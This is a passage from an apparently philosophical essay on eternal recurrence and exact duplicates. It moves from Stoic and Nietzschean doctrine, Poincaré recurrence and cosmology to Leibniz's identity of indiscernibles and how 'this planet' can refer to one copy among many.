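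Very little of the early Stoics' writing survives, and Salles warns that some later writers who reported their views deliberately distorted them. The strongest version of the doctrine comes from Nemesius, a Christian bishop of about 400 AD. In his account, the world burns when the planets return to the positions they had when the world first formed. Socrates and Plato will then live again among the same friends and fellow citizens, and every city, village and field will return. Sententiae Antiquae's *When This is All Over, It Will Happen Again* translates his closing words as "everything is indistinguishable down to the smallest detail". Nemesius adds that the gods, who survive the fire, know everything that will happen in later cycles because they have followed one.

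Ancient writers used the term "Great Year" for the time the planets take to return to an earlier arrangement. Hall (2024), in *Same as It Ever Was*, puts it at about 36,000 years, though Cicero wrote that people hotly debated its length.

### The same Socrates or another exactly like him

Eudemus, a pupil of Aristotle, had already asked what "the same" means in such a doctrine. Spring comes back every year, but only in that one spring is like another. Some Pythagoreans believed that the very same things return. In that case, Eudemus told his listeners, he would one day talk to them again, staff in hand, while they sat just as they were sitting now. He added that the time would be the same too. Aristotle's school treated time as a measure of motion, so if all the motions were the same, nothing would distinguish the second time from the first. Hall concludes that it is then unclear whether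 anything has happened more than once.

The reports disagree about what the Stoics believed. Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle around 200 AD, reports that, according to the Stoic Chrysippus, the same things return "in number", including each individual person. The returning Socrates would then be Socrates himself. *D'Aristote aux stoïciens* (D'Jeranian, 2024) collects these passages in French.

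In *Contra Celsum*, written in the third century, the Christian theologian Origen reports that some Stoics avoided saying that Socrates would live again. They expected a duplicate of him, who would marry a woman exactly like Xanthippe and face accusers exactly like Anytus and Meletus. Elsewhere in the book, Origen makes fun of a Socrates who will put on exactly similar clothes and live in exactly similar poverty. He could not see how the world could be the same world if the people in it were only alike. The objection is fair, but these Stoics could have replied that the next world is also a different world exactly like this one.

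A third group gave up exact repetition. Origen mentions Stoics who were embarrassed by the doctrine and allowed very slight variation from one cycle to the next. Alexander describes a version in which only external details vary. Dion, the standard example of a person in Stoic logic, can lose his freckles without becoming someone else. In the same way, he could return without them in a later cycle and still be Dion. This version makes it easy to tell the cycles apart, but Schapiro objects that it conflicts with the Stoic belief that causes fix every event, since the same causes would have to produce freckles in one cycle and not in another.

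Alexander also used the doctrine against Chrysippus's logic. Chrysippus held that "Dion is dead" can become true, but that "this man is dead", said while pointing at Dion, never can, because after Dion's death there is no living man to point at. Alexander replied that, by Chrysippus's own account, Dion will come back after the fire, and someone could then point at him and truthfully say that this man's soul and body had once been separated. The reply works only if the man who returns is Dion himself, because a different man exactly like Dion would never have died.

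Recurrence posed a particular problem for the Stoics because they held that two distinct things always differ in some discernible way. Anyone exactly like Socrates would therefore have to be Socrates, and a cycle exactly like this one would have to be this one. The later commentator Simplicius reports that they asked whether I am one and the same now and in the next world, or whether belonging to different worlds makes me two. The answer depends on whether distinct things can be exactly alike, which philosophers still dispute.

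### Nietzsche's demon

In section 341 of *The Gay Science* (1882), Friedrich Nietzsche imagines that a demon visits you at night and tells you that you will have to live your life innumerable times more, with every pain and joy in it, "all in the same succession and sequence". Even the spider and the moonlight between the trees will return. Nietzsche asks whether you would curse the demon or tell it that you had never heard anything more divine.

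Jenkins, in *Time and Personal Identity in Nietzsche’s Theory of Eternal Recurrence*, summarises the demon's theory as a single series of events, including your life, that repeats infinitely many times. This is strict recurrence. Nietzsche's demon passage contains no argument that the theory is true, and many readers take the passage as a test of how someone feels about their own life.

Schwitzgebel thinks Nietzsche's demon was partly right. He argues that if particles keep moving forever after the stars have died, chance will eventually assemble them into a near-duplicate of the whole galaxy, and will do so infinitely often. He doubts that your duplicates in those galaxies would be you, because they would have no special causal connection to you. The recurrence would also be only statistical, whereas the demon promised a life with nothing new in it.

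Nietzsche attempted a proof of eternal recurrence in his notebooks. He argued that the amount of force in the universe is finite, so it can form only finitely many combinations. Since time is infinite, the combinations must eventually repeat. Each combination determines the ones that follow it, so the whole series repeats in the same order. He never published this proof, and some scholars suspect that he did not trust it.

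Long division shows how the reasoning is meant to work. Dividing 1 by 7 leaves the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. Only finitely many remainders are possible, and each one fixes the next, so once a remainder comes back, the digits 142857 must repeat for ever. Both conditions are needed to guarantee this. A die also has finitely many faces, but one throw does not fix the next, so the faces keep coming back in no regular order.

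Even with both conditions, the starting point may never return. Dividing 1 by 6 gives 0.1666…, and the calculation starts with a remainder of 1, which never recurs because every later remainder is 4. Nietzsche could avoid this problem by assuming that the past is infinite too. Any opening stretch that happens only once would then have ended long ago, so the present would belong to the part that repeats.

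### Simmel's three wheels

The weak step is the inference from finite force to finitely many combinations. Georg Simmel, a German philosopher and sociologist, attacked this inference with an example of three wheels of equal size on one axle. Each wheel has a mark on its rim, and the three marks start in line. The second wheel turns twice as fast as the first, and the third turns at 1/π times the speed of the first.

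Suppose the marks line up again after the first wheel has made n turns. The second wheel has then made 2n turns, n more than the first. Their marks line up only when one wheel is a whole number of turns ahead of the other, so n must be a whole number, and the first mark is back where it started. The third mark must be there too, so the third wheel has also made a whole number of turns, m. It has made n/π turns, so m = n/π and π = n/m. But π is irrational, so it cannot be the ratio of two whole numbers. The marks therefore never line up again, even though there are only three wheels and each turns at a constant speed.

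The ancient Great Year has the same weakness. If the periods of two planets have an irrational ratio, the planets will never return to exactly the same arrangement, as Nicole Oresme argued in the fourteenth century.

The marks do come very close to lining up, however. After 3 turns of the first wheel, the first two marks are back at the start and the third is about 16 degrees short. After 22 turns the third is only one degree off, because 22/7 is close to π. After 355 turns it is about three thousandths of a degree off, and if the wheels turn for long enough, the marks will come within any given tolerance.

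Simmel's wheels can stop anywhere on a circle, so they have infinitely many possible positions. If Garriga and Vilenkin's count is right, a region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states, which would repair the step in Nietzsche's argument that Simmel attacked. But in quantum mechanics one such state can lead to many different ones, so Nietzsche's other condition, that each state determines the next, fails. States can then recur at most statistically, like the rolls of a die, and not in a fixed cycle like the digits in a long division.

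### Poincaré's theorem

In 1890 the mathematician Henri Poincaré proved that near returns like those of the wheels are normal in a large class of physical systems. The state of a gas, for example, consists of the positions and velocities of all its molecules, and a single point in an abstract space can represent it. If the gas is in a sealed box with a fixed amount of energy, the walls limit the positions and the energy limits the velocities, so the possible states fill a finite volume of that space. The gas will then return infinitely often to within any chosen distance of its starting state. Some starting states may never come back, but together they have zero volume.

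The proof starts with all the states within some small distance of the starting state and follows where they go after one minute, two minutes, and so on. Newton's laws can stretch and twist this set of states, but they keep its volume the same. A finite space cannot hold infinitely many separate sets of equal volume, so two of them must overlap, say those at minutes 3 and 10. Running both back by three minutes shows that the sets at minutes 0 and 7 also overlap, so some states from the original set are back in it after seven minutes. A little more work shows that nearly all the states in the set return, and keep returning.

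A near return falls short of strict recurrence, because the gas only roughly retraces its earlier course, and small differences soon grow until it does something else. The theorem also falls short of full statistical recurrence, because it covers only states near the starting one. For every possible state to recur, the system must also move through all the states its energy allows. Physicists call such a system ergodic, and they often assume ergodicity without being able to prove it.

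In 1896 Ernst Zermelo used Poincaré's theorem to challenge Ludwig Boltzmann, who had used the motion of molecules to explain why entropy, a measure of disorder, increases. If all the gas in a box starts in the left half, it spreads out, and nobody ever sees it gather there again. Zermelo pointed out that, by the theorem, it must eventually do so, and therefore the mechanics of molecules cannot yield a law that entropy never decreases.

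Boltzmann accepted the theorem and replied that the law describes what is probable. The wait is so long that the return makes no practical difference. If each of 100 molecules is equally likely to be in either half of a container, the chance that all of them are on the left is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. If they took up a fresh random arrangement every second, this would happen about once in 4 × 10²² years, or three trillion times the present age of the universe. For a near return of every molecule in a cubic centimetre of gas, Boltzmann estimated a time that would take trillions of digits to write out.

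In a second reply, in 1897, Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole might be in a disordered equilibrium, and that the orderly part we live in might be a rare fluctuation. This idea leads to what physicists now call Boltzmann brains, which are single brains formed by random motion, complete with false memories of a life on Earth. Small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, so such a brain would form much more often than a real Earth with a long history. If the universe lasts long enough, nearly everyone with your present experiences would be a Boltzmann brain. You would then have no reason to trust the memories and records that led you to believe the theory. Schwitzgebel notes that the problem disappears if some other process, such as new episodes of inflation, makes ordinary galaxies fast enough to outnumber the brains. In any case, a Boltzmann brain would not be a duplicate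 of yours, since it would lack your brain's history.

### An expanding universe

Our universe does not look like a sealed box, because space is expanding. Matter has more and more room, and the volume of possible states has no obvious limit. Under these conditions, infinite time alone does not guarantee that matter will return to an earlier arrangement. For example, a walker who takes random steps forever along a line or on a flat grid is certain to return to the starting point, but on a three-dimensional grid the chance of ever returning is only about 34%.

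As with copies in infinite space, new Earths will keep appearing only if the chance of one in each successive billion years does not shrink too fast. Schwitzgebel's argument, which relies on particles that move forever, therefore needs something to keep that chance from shrinking too fast.

Dark energy, which is whatever makes the expansion of space speed up, might do this. In the simplest theory, it is a cosmological constant, meaning its density never changes. An observer in the far future would then have a horizon about 17 billion light-years away, and nothing from beyond it could ever reach them. The horizon would give off extremely faint radiation, with a temperature of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. The space inside would never cool below that temperature, and its entropy could not exceed about 10¹²².

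Dyson, Kleban and Susskind (2002), in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant*, treated this space as a closed system with finitely many independent quantum states, so a quantum version of Poincaré's theorem applies. The phase of each energy level turns at a steady rate, like one of Simmel's wheels, and the system comes back close to an earlier state whenever all the phases nearly line up. Close returns are certain, typically after about 10^(10¹²²) years, but an exact return would be a coincidence.

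Some of these returns would go back to conditions like those of the early universe, and an Earth with a real history could then form again. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind saw this as a problem because a universe could support life without starting in nearly as orderly a state as ours did, and fluctuations into less orderly states are far more common. Most observers should therefore find themselves in a universe visibly different from ours, for example one with a hotter microwave background. They suggested that perhaps we do not live in a world with a true cosmological constant.

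Two papers give other reasons to doubt that the returns would happen. In *De Sitter Vacua in String Theory* (2003), Kachru, Kallosh, Linde and Trivedi argued that under certain conditions a space of this kind in string theory always decays before it has time to recur. In *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* (2014), Boddy, Carroll and Pollack argued that nothing need fluctuate at all. As space expands, disturbances pass out through the horizon, and the region inside settles into a state that no longer changes. A measuring device would give varying results in such a state, which is why people often describe it as full of fluctuations. But empty space contains no device or anything else to record a result, so on their account no brains or galaxies ever form there.

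Boddy, Carroll and Pollack's conclusion depends on how many quantum states there are. If the space inside the horizon is part of a larger system with infinitely many states, the disturbances can leave permanently. If it is a closed system with finitely many, they agree that it must recur. Nobody knows which description is right. They also assume that quantum states never collapse at random. If they do collapse, the fluctuations could still occur. By the same reasoning, they suspect that eternal inflation is much less common than cosmologists suppose, so anyone who accepts their reasoning has less reason to expect copies in either space or time.

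### Changing dark energy and cyclic models

The case for recurrence also requires dark energy to stay constant forever, and recent measurements make that less certain. In March 2025 the DESI collaboration combined its distance measurements with data on the cosmic microwave background and found that changing dark energy fitted better than constant dark energy, by 3.1 standard deviations. Adding supernova data gave between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on the supernova sample used. In November 2025 the Dark Energy Survey recalibrated the supernova data behind the 4.2 figure, which lowered it to 3.2. This is a stronger hint than the one for curved space, but physicists usually require five standard deviations to claim a discovery.

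In the models that fit best, dark energy has been weakening for the last few billion years. These data about the past are compatible with several futures. If dark energy levels off at a lower positive value, the argument of Dyson, Kleban and Susskind still applies, but the horizon would be larger and recurrence would take even longer. If it fades to nothing, the horizon keeps growing and there is no finite system to recur. If it becomes negative, the expansion will stop and reverse. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, fitted a model of this kind to the data and found that the universe would collapse when it was about 33 billion years old.

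A collapse would leave only a finite time for events to recur, but a new expansion might follow. Hall recounts that Alexander Friedmann, whose work was fundamental to the big bang theory, considered cycles of expansion and collapse in the 1920s, and that Einstein favoured them for a time in the early 1930s. Neither expected particular people or events to return. Richard Tolman then showed that entropy would build up from one cycle to the next and make each cycle longer than the last, so the cycles could not repeat exactly.

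Later models are meant to get rid of the entropy. In 2001 Khoury, Ovrut, Steinhardt and Turok proposed that the big bang was a collision, and called their theory "ekpyrotic" after the Stoic word for the great fire. Steinhardt and Turok developed it into a cyclic model in 2002. In a version that Ijjas and Steinhardt published in 2019, space expands enormously in each cycle and contracts only a little before the next one begins. This spreads the entropy from earlier cycles so thinly that a region like ours contains almost none of it. Dark energy has to weaken and give way to contraction in this model, so its supporters welcome the recent measurements, though many other theories fit them equally well.

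In 2022 Kinney and Stein argued that cycles of this growing kind cannot extend back forever, so there would have been a first one, contrary to what the Stoics believed. But copies of Earth require only that the cycles continue forever into the future. Quantum fluctuations give each cycle slightly different starting conditions, so the argument for copies in distant regions of infinite space also applies to successive cycles, under the same assumptions.

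The wait for an exact duplicate would be as extreme as the distance to one in space. If each cycle produced one new region the size of our observable universe, the next exact match for ours would be roughly 10^(10¹¹⁵) cycles away, based on Tegmark's count of possible states. Nearly all the cycles in between would contain no Earth, and far more would contain a near-duplicate of Earth than an exact one.

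## Whether duplicates differ in anything

Exact duplicates match in every internal detail, but their surroundings may differ. In a random infinite space, each copy of Earth almost certainly has surroundings that no other copy shares, if one looks far enough out. If history repeats exactly, without beginning or end, every cycle has the same past and future, so the Earths in different cycles also have the same surroundings. Some philosophers would conclude that there is then only one Earth.

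### Copies in a random space

A simple model of space is an infinite three-dimensional grid of cells, each marked heads or tails by the toss of a fair coin. A block of 1,000 cells stands for Earth. Its pattern recurs infinitely often, as our history does in infinite space, and so does the pattern of any larger finite block around it. For any finite distance, infinitely many copies of Earth therefore have surroundings that match ours out to that distance.

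This does not mean that any copy's surroundings match ours out to infinity. That would require the entire grid to look the same after a shift that moved our Earth onto the copy. If the shift were seven cells to the east, then along one row cell 0 would have to match cell 7, cell 14 match cell 21, cell 28 match cell 35, and so on forever. No cell belongs to more than one of these pairs, so each pair has an independent 50% chance of matching. Ten pairs all match about one time in a thousand, and a hundred pairs about one time in 10³⁰. The chance that infinitely many pairs all match is zero.

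By the same reasoning, every other shift has zero chance of leaving the pattern unchanged. Three whole numbers specify a shift on a grid by giving the distances to move east, north and up. There are infinitely many such triples, but they can all be put in a numbered list, and their chances add up to 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is zero. So with probability 1, no shift leaves the pattern unchanged, and no two Earths share all their surroundings. The proof needs the list because chances of zero can't be added up this way over a continuous range, such as the points on a dartboard.

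This is compatible with every finite neighbourhood repeating endlessly. For any distance, there is a copy whose surroundings match ours that far out, but no copy's surroundings match ours at every distance. In the same way, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

In real space, unlike on the grid, neighbouring regions are not independent, but the proof still works if the pairs are far from one another and each has some fixed chance of failing to match. Real space also has no known grid, so a shift can have any length. But shifts that differ by less than the finest detail physics allows have nearly the same effect, so one can sort them into countably many groups and rule out each group in turn, using a slightly looser standard of matching.

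Most copies have surroundings that differ from ours just outside the region that has to match. If the block for Earth measures ten cells each way, the next layer around it contains 728 cells, and only one copy in 2⁷²⁸ matches that layer too. By the same reasoning, nearly all the regions that match our observable universe have different surroundings not far past their horizons. Their astronomers cannot tell which region they live in, because the matching history includes the same photographs and measurements that ours have. Garriga and Vilenkin point out in *Many worlds in one* that light from other regions may arrive later, and that travellers might eventually compare histories. If dark energy stays constant, however, light from distant enough regions will never arrive, and some of the differences will never be visible.

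The surroundings of any two copies differ at some finite distance, so a finite description is enough to tell those two apart. But a description of a finite neighbourhood, however detailed, fits infinitely many copies, so only an infinitely long description of the surroundings could single out one.

### Penrose tilings

The tilings that the mathematician Roger Penrose discovered in the 1970s combine the same two features without randomness. One version uses two shapes, a kite and a dart, with rules about which edges may meet. The tiles can cover an infinite floor, and every finite patch recurs infinitely often. John Conway showed that another copy of any patch lies within about twice the patch's width, whereas copies of Earth in a random space would be extremely far apart.

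Even so, no shift maps a whole Penrose tiling onto itself. One can redraw any such tiling, in exactly one way, as a tiling of kites and darts about 1.6 times larger, and repeat this to get ever larger tiles. A shift that left the original tiling unchanged would also leave all the larger tilings unchanged. Eventually the tiles would be so large that a shifted tile would overlap its old position. The tiling would then contain two different tiles that overlap, which is impossible.

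Someone who lived on the floor and could see only a limited distance would never find out where she was, or even which Penrose tiling she was on. There are infinitely many different Penrose tilings, and every finite patch in one also appears in all the others.

### Cycles without beginning or end

Strict recurrence is like the sequence …ABCDABCDABCD… continued forever in both directions. Shifting the sequence by four letters moves each A to the position of the next and leaves the sequence unchanged. A description that uses only general terms, without naming a particular cycle, must therefore fit every A if it fits one. So no such description can single out one cycle, even if it is infinitely long and covers all of history.

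If there were a first cycle, each cycle would differ from the others in how many cycles came before it. The first would have none, the second would have one, and so on. A last cycle would also distinguish them, since one could count backwards from it.

Copies in space can be just as hard to tell apart as these cycles. In *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity*, Adams (1979) imagines a universe that repeats itself in every direction "like a monstrous three-dimensional wallpaper pattern". Every Earth in it would have exactly the same surroundings. Statistical recurrence is more like the random space, because what happens in each period is random. The argument about shifts therefore applies to time as well, and with probability 1 no two Earths share their whole past and future.

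### Leibniz's principle

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that no two things are ever exactly alike, a principle philosophers call the identity of indiscernibles. In a letter to the English philosopher Samuel Clarke, which The Newton Project has published online, Leibniz recalls a gentleman who told Princess Sophia that he could find two leaves perfectly alike. She challenged him to do it, and he ran all over the garden at Herrenhausen without success. Leibniz writes that to suppose two things are indiscernible is "to suppose the same thing under two Names".

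What the principle implies depends on which properties count. If being this very planet were one of them, the principle would be trivially true, because only one planet can have that property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* explains that philosophers therefore usually restrict the principle to properties that mention no particular thing. Being next to a tower counts, but being next to the Eiffel Tower does not. A weaker version of the principle also counts a thing's relations to its surroundings, while a stronger version counts only its intrinsic properties.

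On the weaker version, the copies of Earth in a random space are distinct planets because their distant surroundings differ. The stronger version rules out such copies, since exact duplicates share all their intrinsic properties. Leibniz accepted the stronger version. In *Leibniz’s Letter to Casati (1689)* (2012), he denies that two things can differ in a purely extrinsic way. He argued for a kind of recurrence, in which he would one day live in Hanover again, "writing letters to the same friends with the same meaning". But *Leibniz on Human Finitude, Progress, and Eternal Recurrence* (2018) explains that his argument does not extend to an absolutely identical future. He thought there would always be differences, though some would be too slight for any book to record, so he could accept near-duplicates of himself but not exact ones.

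If Garriga and Vilenkin are right about the copies, the stronger version is false. Someone could still defend it by claiming that regions that match at the finest level known to physics differ in some undiscovered way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly points out that having no reason to believe particles differ is not the same as having a reason to deny it. But apart from the principle itself, there is little reason to expect such a difference between the copies.

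Strictly recurring cycles are a problem even for the weaker version, because they have the same surroundings as well as the same contents. The principle implies that there cannot be two such cycles, which is why the Stoics, who accepted it, had so much difficulty with the returning Socrates.

### Recurrence as a loop of time

If there is only one cycle, it might begin and end. That would violate the doctrine of recurrence, which requires every event to have something before it and something after it. A closed loop of time would meet this requirement.

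Hacking (1975), in *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, discusses an example from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, a series of sounds that repeats A, B, C, D endlessly, with no first or last sound. Hacking argues that a follower of Leibniz can describe this as just four sounds, each occurring once. If time is circular, none of the four is first, because D comes before A, A before B, B before C, and C before the very same D.

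The two descriptions differ on how many things there are. Gilmore and Kierland, in *Doing for Circular Time What Shoemaker Did for Time without Change*, imagine a man called Spiro who lives for 70 years in a loop of time only 30 years long. At some moments he is present three times, as an infant and as the young man and older man who look after him. If time were instead an endless line along which the same events repeated, there would be infinitely many men exactly like Spiro, each looked after in infancy by two others.

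The main reply to Leibniz is that things can be distinct even if no description distinguishes them. Black (1952), in *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, imagines a universe that contains only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile across. They have the same temperature and colour, and each is two miles from a sphere just like itself, so they share their relations as well as their intrinsic properties. Yet there seem to be two of them. Adams thinks the same could be true of the events in endless identical cycles. He also imagines that you have a twin elsewhere in the universe whose life matches yours except on one night when you are both 27. You dream of a dragon with ten horns, and your twin dreams of one with seven. You are obviously two people, and you were already two at 22, when nothing had yet distinguished you. Adams concludes that you would still have been two if the dreams had been the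 same.

Hacking denies that Black's example forces us to count two spheres. In a tightly curved space, someone could leave a single sphere, travel two miles in a straight line and arrive back at it. He thinks "one sphere in curved space" and "two spheres in ordinary space" describe the same possible reality equally well. Adams replies that the difference between one sphere and two can be a real difference in its own right. He argues that if we were standing on one of them, we would understand what it meant to say that this sphere was not that one.

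Adams's argument from the twins is harder to answer by redescribing the case, and it also applies to cycles. Suppose that history repeats forever, except that the Stoics' Dion has an extra freckle in exactly one cycle. All the cycles are distinct even by Leibniz's standard, since one comes just before the freckle, another two cycles before it, and so on. If Leibniz's principle is true, removing the freckle would leave one cycle where there had been infinitely many. This is hard to believe, though a follower of Leibniz could insist that a history without the freckle has to be a loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related criticism that Adams's step from almost alike to exactly alike either lacks support or makes the almost identical twins unnecessary.

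Murphy (2025), in *Haecceitism and Symmetry-Breaking*, considers two spheres that match for one second, after which one ceases to exist and the other lasts a second longer. It seems that either could have been the survivor, but the two outcomes would differ only in which sphere survived. Murphy examines several ways of denying that there are two possible outcomes and finds significant drawbacks in all of them.

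Some interpreters of the Stoics have tried to keep both Leibniz's principle and a series of separate cycles. Schapiro reports a proposal by Salles that the order of time does not depend on events, so the cycles differ in when they happen. But the moments of an endless, uniform time would also be exactly alike, so the principle may rule out distinct moments too. Schapiro suggests instead that the divine mind recognises the end of each cycle and the start of the next, and that this recognition orders the cycles. These acts of recognition would also be exactly alike. Schapiro replies that they are still distinct because each makes a different transition, but this seems to assume the distinctness it was meant to explain.

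### Evidence for a loop

Gilmore and Kierland quote the philosopher William Newton-Smith, who thought that no observation could distinguish a loop from an endless series of identical cycles. Historical records might show that everything had happened before, 12,000 years ago, but the records would look the same either way. W. V. Quine went further and called the hypotheses "two formulations of a single theory".

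Susan Weir, whose argument Gilmore and Kierland also report, suggested a way to tell repeating cycles from a single loop in time. Suppose people had good evidence both that history repeats exactly and that some events happen by chance. If each cycle included only 100 tosses of a fair coin, the chance that the next cycle would repeat all the results would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. In a loop, the tosses happen only once, so no second set of results has to match. Exact repetition in a world with chance events would therefore be strong evidence for a loop.

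Gilmore and Kierland's own argument does not rely on chance. They imagine that all the evidence supports a simple law on which every particle of a certain kind lasts exactly 12,000 years. Physicists then find a particle of this kind that exists at all times and has no beginning or end. If time is an endless line, this particle lasts for ever and breaks the law. If time is a loop 12,000 years long, the particle lasts exactly 12,000 years and obeys the law, so the law's simplicity is a reason to think that time is a loop.

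Both arguments assume that people could first establish that history repeats exactly, and nobody has any evidence that it does. If quantum events really happen by chance, and independently in each cycle, Weir's reasoning implies that strict recurrence would be much easier to explain as a loop. In a loop, Earth has no duplicates because it exists only once.

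## What "this planet" refers to

A woman thinks, "I want this planet to stay habitable." If infinite space contains copies of Earth, infinitely many women exactly like her think the same words. Her thought may be about only the planet she is on, or about every planet that matches it. Her words and everything in her brain are the same either way.

Philosophers have three main accounts of what determines which thing a thought is about. It may be whatever fits a description in the thinker's mind, whatever caused the thought in the right way, or whatever the thinker is pointing at or standing on. In ordinary life, all three usually pick out the same thing. If that thing has exact duplicates, the description fits every copy, but the other two accounts still seem to pick out one.

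### Reference by description

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, Bertrand Russell held that "The F is G" means that there is exactly one F and it is G. On this analysis, "The planet with a city called Lisbon on a river called the Tagus is habitable" is false if there are two such planets, even if both are habitable. A speaker could drop the requirement that there be only one, but then her sentence would no longer be about any particular planet.

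The British philosopher P. F. Strawson discussed this difficulty in *Individuals* (1959), noting that however fully someone describes a sector of the universe, another sector might match it in every detail. Bayne (2005), in *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound*, explains that adding detail to a description makes it less likely to fit two things but more likely to fit nothing. In infinite space, extra detail doesn't even make a second match less likely, because any finite description that fits one copy of Earth fits infinitely many.

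Even words such as "first" and "only", as in Strawson's example "the first dog born at sea", do not guarantee a single object, because duplicates share a history. If the dog was born 13.8 billion years after the big bang, infinitely many duplicates of it were born when the universe was the same age, so none of them was first.

Strawson's solution was to start from something in view. In a passage Bayne quotes, Strawson writes that by pointing "we can determine a common reference point", from which we can locate everything else by distance and direction. "The lighthouse two kilometres west of here" refers to only one lighthouse, even in a universe full of matching lighthouses, because "here" fixes the place. A thinker whose model of the world contained nothing like "here" could not use this solution.

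### Reference by cause and by context

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The trail is not a picture of Churchill, because he had nothing to do with it. Putnam also imagined a sheet of paper, with spilled paint on it that looks just like a tree, falling onto a planet without trees. An inhabitant who sees the sheet may form a mental image that matches yours when you picture a tree, but it seems wrong to call it an image of a tree. Philosophers usually conclude from these examples that a thought is about something only if it has a suitable causal connection to it. Tappenden (2016), in *Against Semantic Externalism and Zombies*, recounts both examples and argues against that conclusion.

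On the causal account, the woman's thought is about the Earth she has walked on, seen and read about. No light, sound or book has reached her from any other copy of it. People who think of a city they have never visited rely on similar connections, through maps and other people's reports.

On the contextual account, words such as "I", "here" and "this" follow a fixed rule, and the situation determines what they refer to. "I" refers to whoever says it, so when two people say "I'm hungry", the word has the same meaning but refers to a different person each time. Likewise, "this planet" normally refers to the planet the speaker is on.

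Cause and context can pick out different planets. Suppose something swapped the woman with her duplicate while both were asleep. When she woke and thought "this planet", her thought would refer to the new planet because of its context. Her childhood memories would still be about the old planet, because events there caused them. If she thought, "This is the planet where I grew up," she would be wrong, though she could never find out. Without such a swap, cause and context pick out the same planet for her.

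Random motion might assemble a brain in empty space, known as a Boltzmann brain, and that brain might have exactly the same thought as a person on Earth. Its description of Earth would fit infinitely many planets, but the brain has never had contact with any of them and isn't standing on one. Its "this planet" therefore refers to nothing on the causal and contextual accounts, which distinguishes both from the descriptive account.

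### Putnam's Twin Earth

In Putnam's best-known example, a planet called Twin Earth is like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Oscar lives on Earth and his double, sometimes called Toscar, lives on Twin Earth, at a time when nobody knows any chemistry. Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and Toscar's refers to XYZ, even though nothing in their minds distinguishes the two liquids. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

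The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls this position externalism. Externalists hold that what a person thinks depends partly on the outside world, while internalists hold that it depends only on what is inside the person's own body, such as the brain. In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers calls a word "Twin-Earthable" if a twin speaker's matching word could apply to different things. "Water" is Twin-Earthable, but "zero" is not.

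Twin Earth is not a duplicate of Earth, because its chemistry is different. Oscar and Toscar aren't quite duplicates either, since human bodies are mostly water. In Tappenden's version, which avoids this problem, electrons come in two varieties, one made of five smaller particles and the other of seven, and no experiment has yet revealed the difference. A person here and a double in a distant region could then have brains that work the same way but refer to different things when they say "electron".

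Exact duplicates match even in undiscovered chemistry, so "water" stands for H₂O on every copy of Earth. Only words for particular things, such as "this lake", could refer to different objects on different copies, and this is easier to argue than Putnam's claim about "water". Tappenden quotes the philosopher Tyler Burge, himself an externalist, who separates what a person thinks from the object the thought applies to. On this view, two doubles who point at different electrons can have the same thought, much as two students can use the same formula with different values of x. So an internalist who rejects Putnam's conclusion about meaning can still accept that the two women on their hills are thinking about different planets.

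*‘Water’ and ‘Water’* criticises Putnam's argument for relying on controversial assumptions about when two utterances are of the same word. These assumptions matter less for "this planet", because each woman is standing on a single planet when she speaks, whether the women use one word or two that sound alike.

### The argument for a single planet

The argument for a single referent starts from the fact that each woman has seen, touched and stood on only one Earth. Such contact, or the speaker's position, determines what a thought that uses "this" is about, so each woman's "this planet" refers to one planet. Although the women are exactly alike, and so are their planets, no two women are talking about the same planet.

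The first step depends on what counts as contact. If one episode of inflation produced all the copies, their histories have a common origin, and early events may have helped cause the thoughts of all the women. But those events are not planets, and each woman learned about her planet through ordinary perception, which connects her to only one Earth.

Her thought can be about this Earth even in a perfectly repetitive universe, such as Adams's three-dimensional wallpaper, where no general fact singles out her planet from the rest. She needs only a relation that connects her to one planet, and standing on it is such a relation. Similarly, if every married couple in a country were exactly alike, each husband would still have one wife.

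The argument applies when the speaker uses "this planet" for an individual thing, but people don't always use "this" that way. A customer who points at a coat in a shop and says "I want this coat" is usually content with another of the same make and size. The woman might likewise be using her planet as a sample of a kind, in which case she has a descriptive goal, whose object is whatever fits a description. If she means the planet she is standing on, whatever it is like, she has an anchored goal, whose object depends on her actual connection to it. An anchored goal is still possible if the planet has duplicates, but then we need to know which of the two goals she has.

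### Not knowing which copy one is

In *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, Tegmark argues that if you have many copies with identical past lives, you could not work out what will happen to you even if you knew everything about the universe. The copies' lives will eventually diverge, and you cannot determine which of them is you, since "they all feel that they are". You can only give probabilities for what you will experience.

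This is a claim about what you can know. Suppose a guest wakes in the dark in a hotel with a thousand identical rooms. She has memorised the floor plan and knows that room 614 will flood at noon. She can't tell whether she is in room 614, but she is in some particular room, and "this room" refers to it. Her statement "this room will flood" is therefore already true or false. Knowing more about the floor plan wouldn't help her find out which, because the plan doesn't show where she is.

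Tegmark's argument doesn't show that the planet or the person is indeterminate. He also says the argument "kills the traditional notion of determinism", which is too strong. Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time fixes everything that happens later. The hotel's plumbing could be fully deterministic even if the guest couldn't tell whether her own bed would get wet.

*Algorithmic idealism* (2024) offers a more radical response. It points out that a cosmological model may estimate how many ordinary brains and Boltzmann brains exist without settling which kind you should believe you are. It finds the same gap when someone is duplicated and wonders what to expect next. The paper takes these gaps as support for giving up the assumption that agents are fundamentally parts of an external world. On such a view, the question of which copy you are might have no answer. But the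 gap in physics does not require this conclusion, just as the guest's ignorance does not show that she isn't in a room.

### Page's argument about the Born rule

The same kind of ignorance causes trouble in quantum theory, where each possible result has a number called an amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. In the rule's usual form, each result corresponds to a projection operator, which works like a yes-or-no question about the quantum state, and the probability of the result is the operator's average value in that state.

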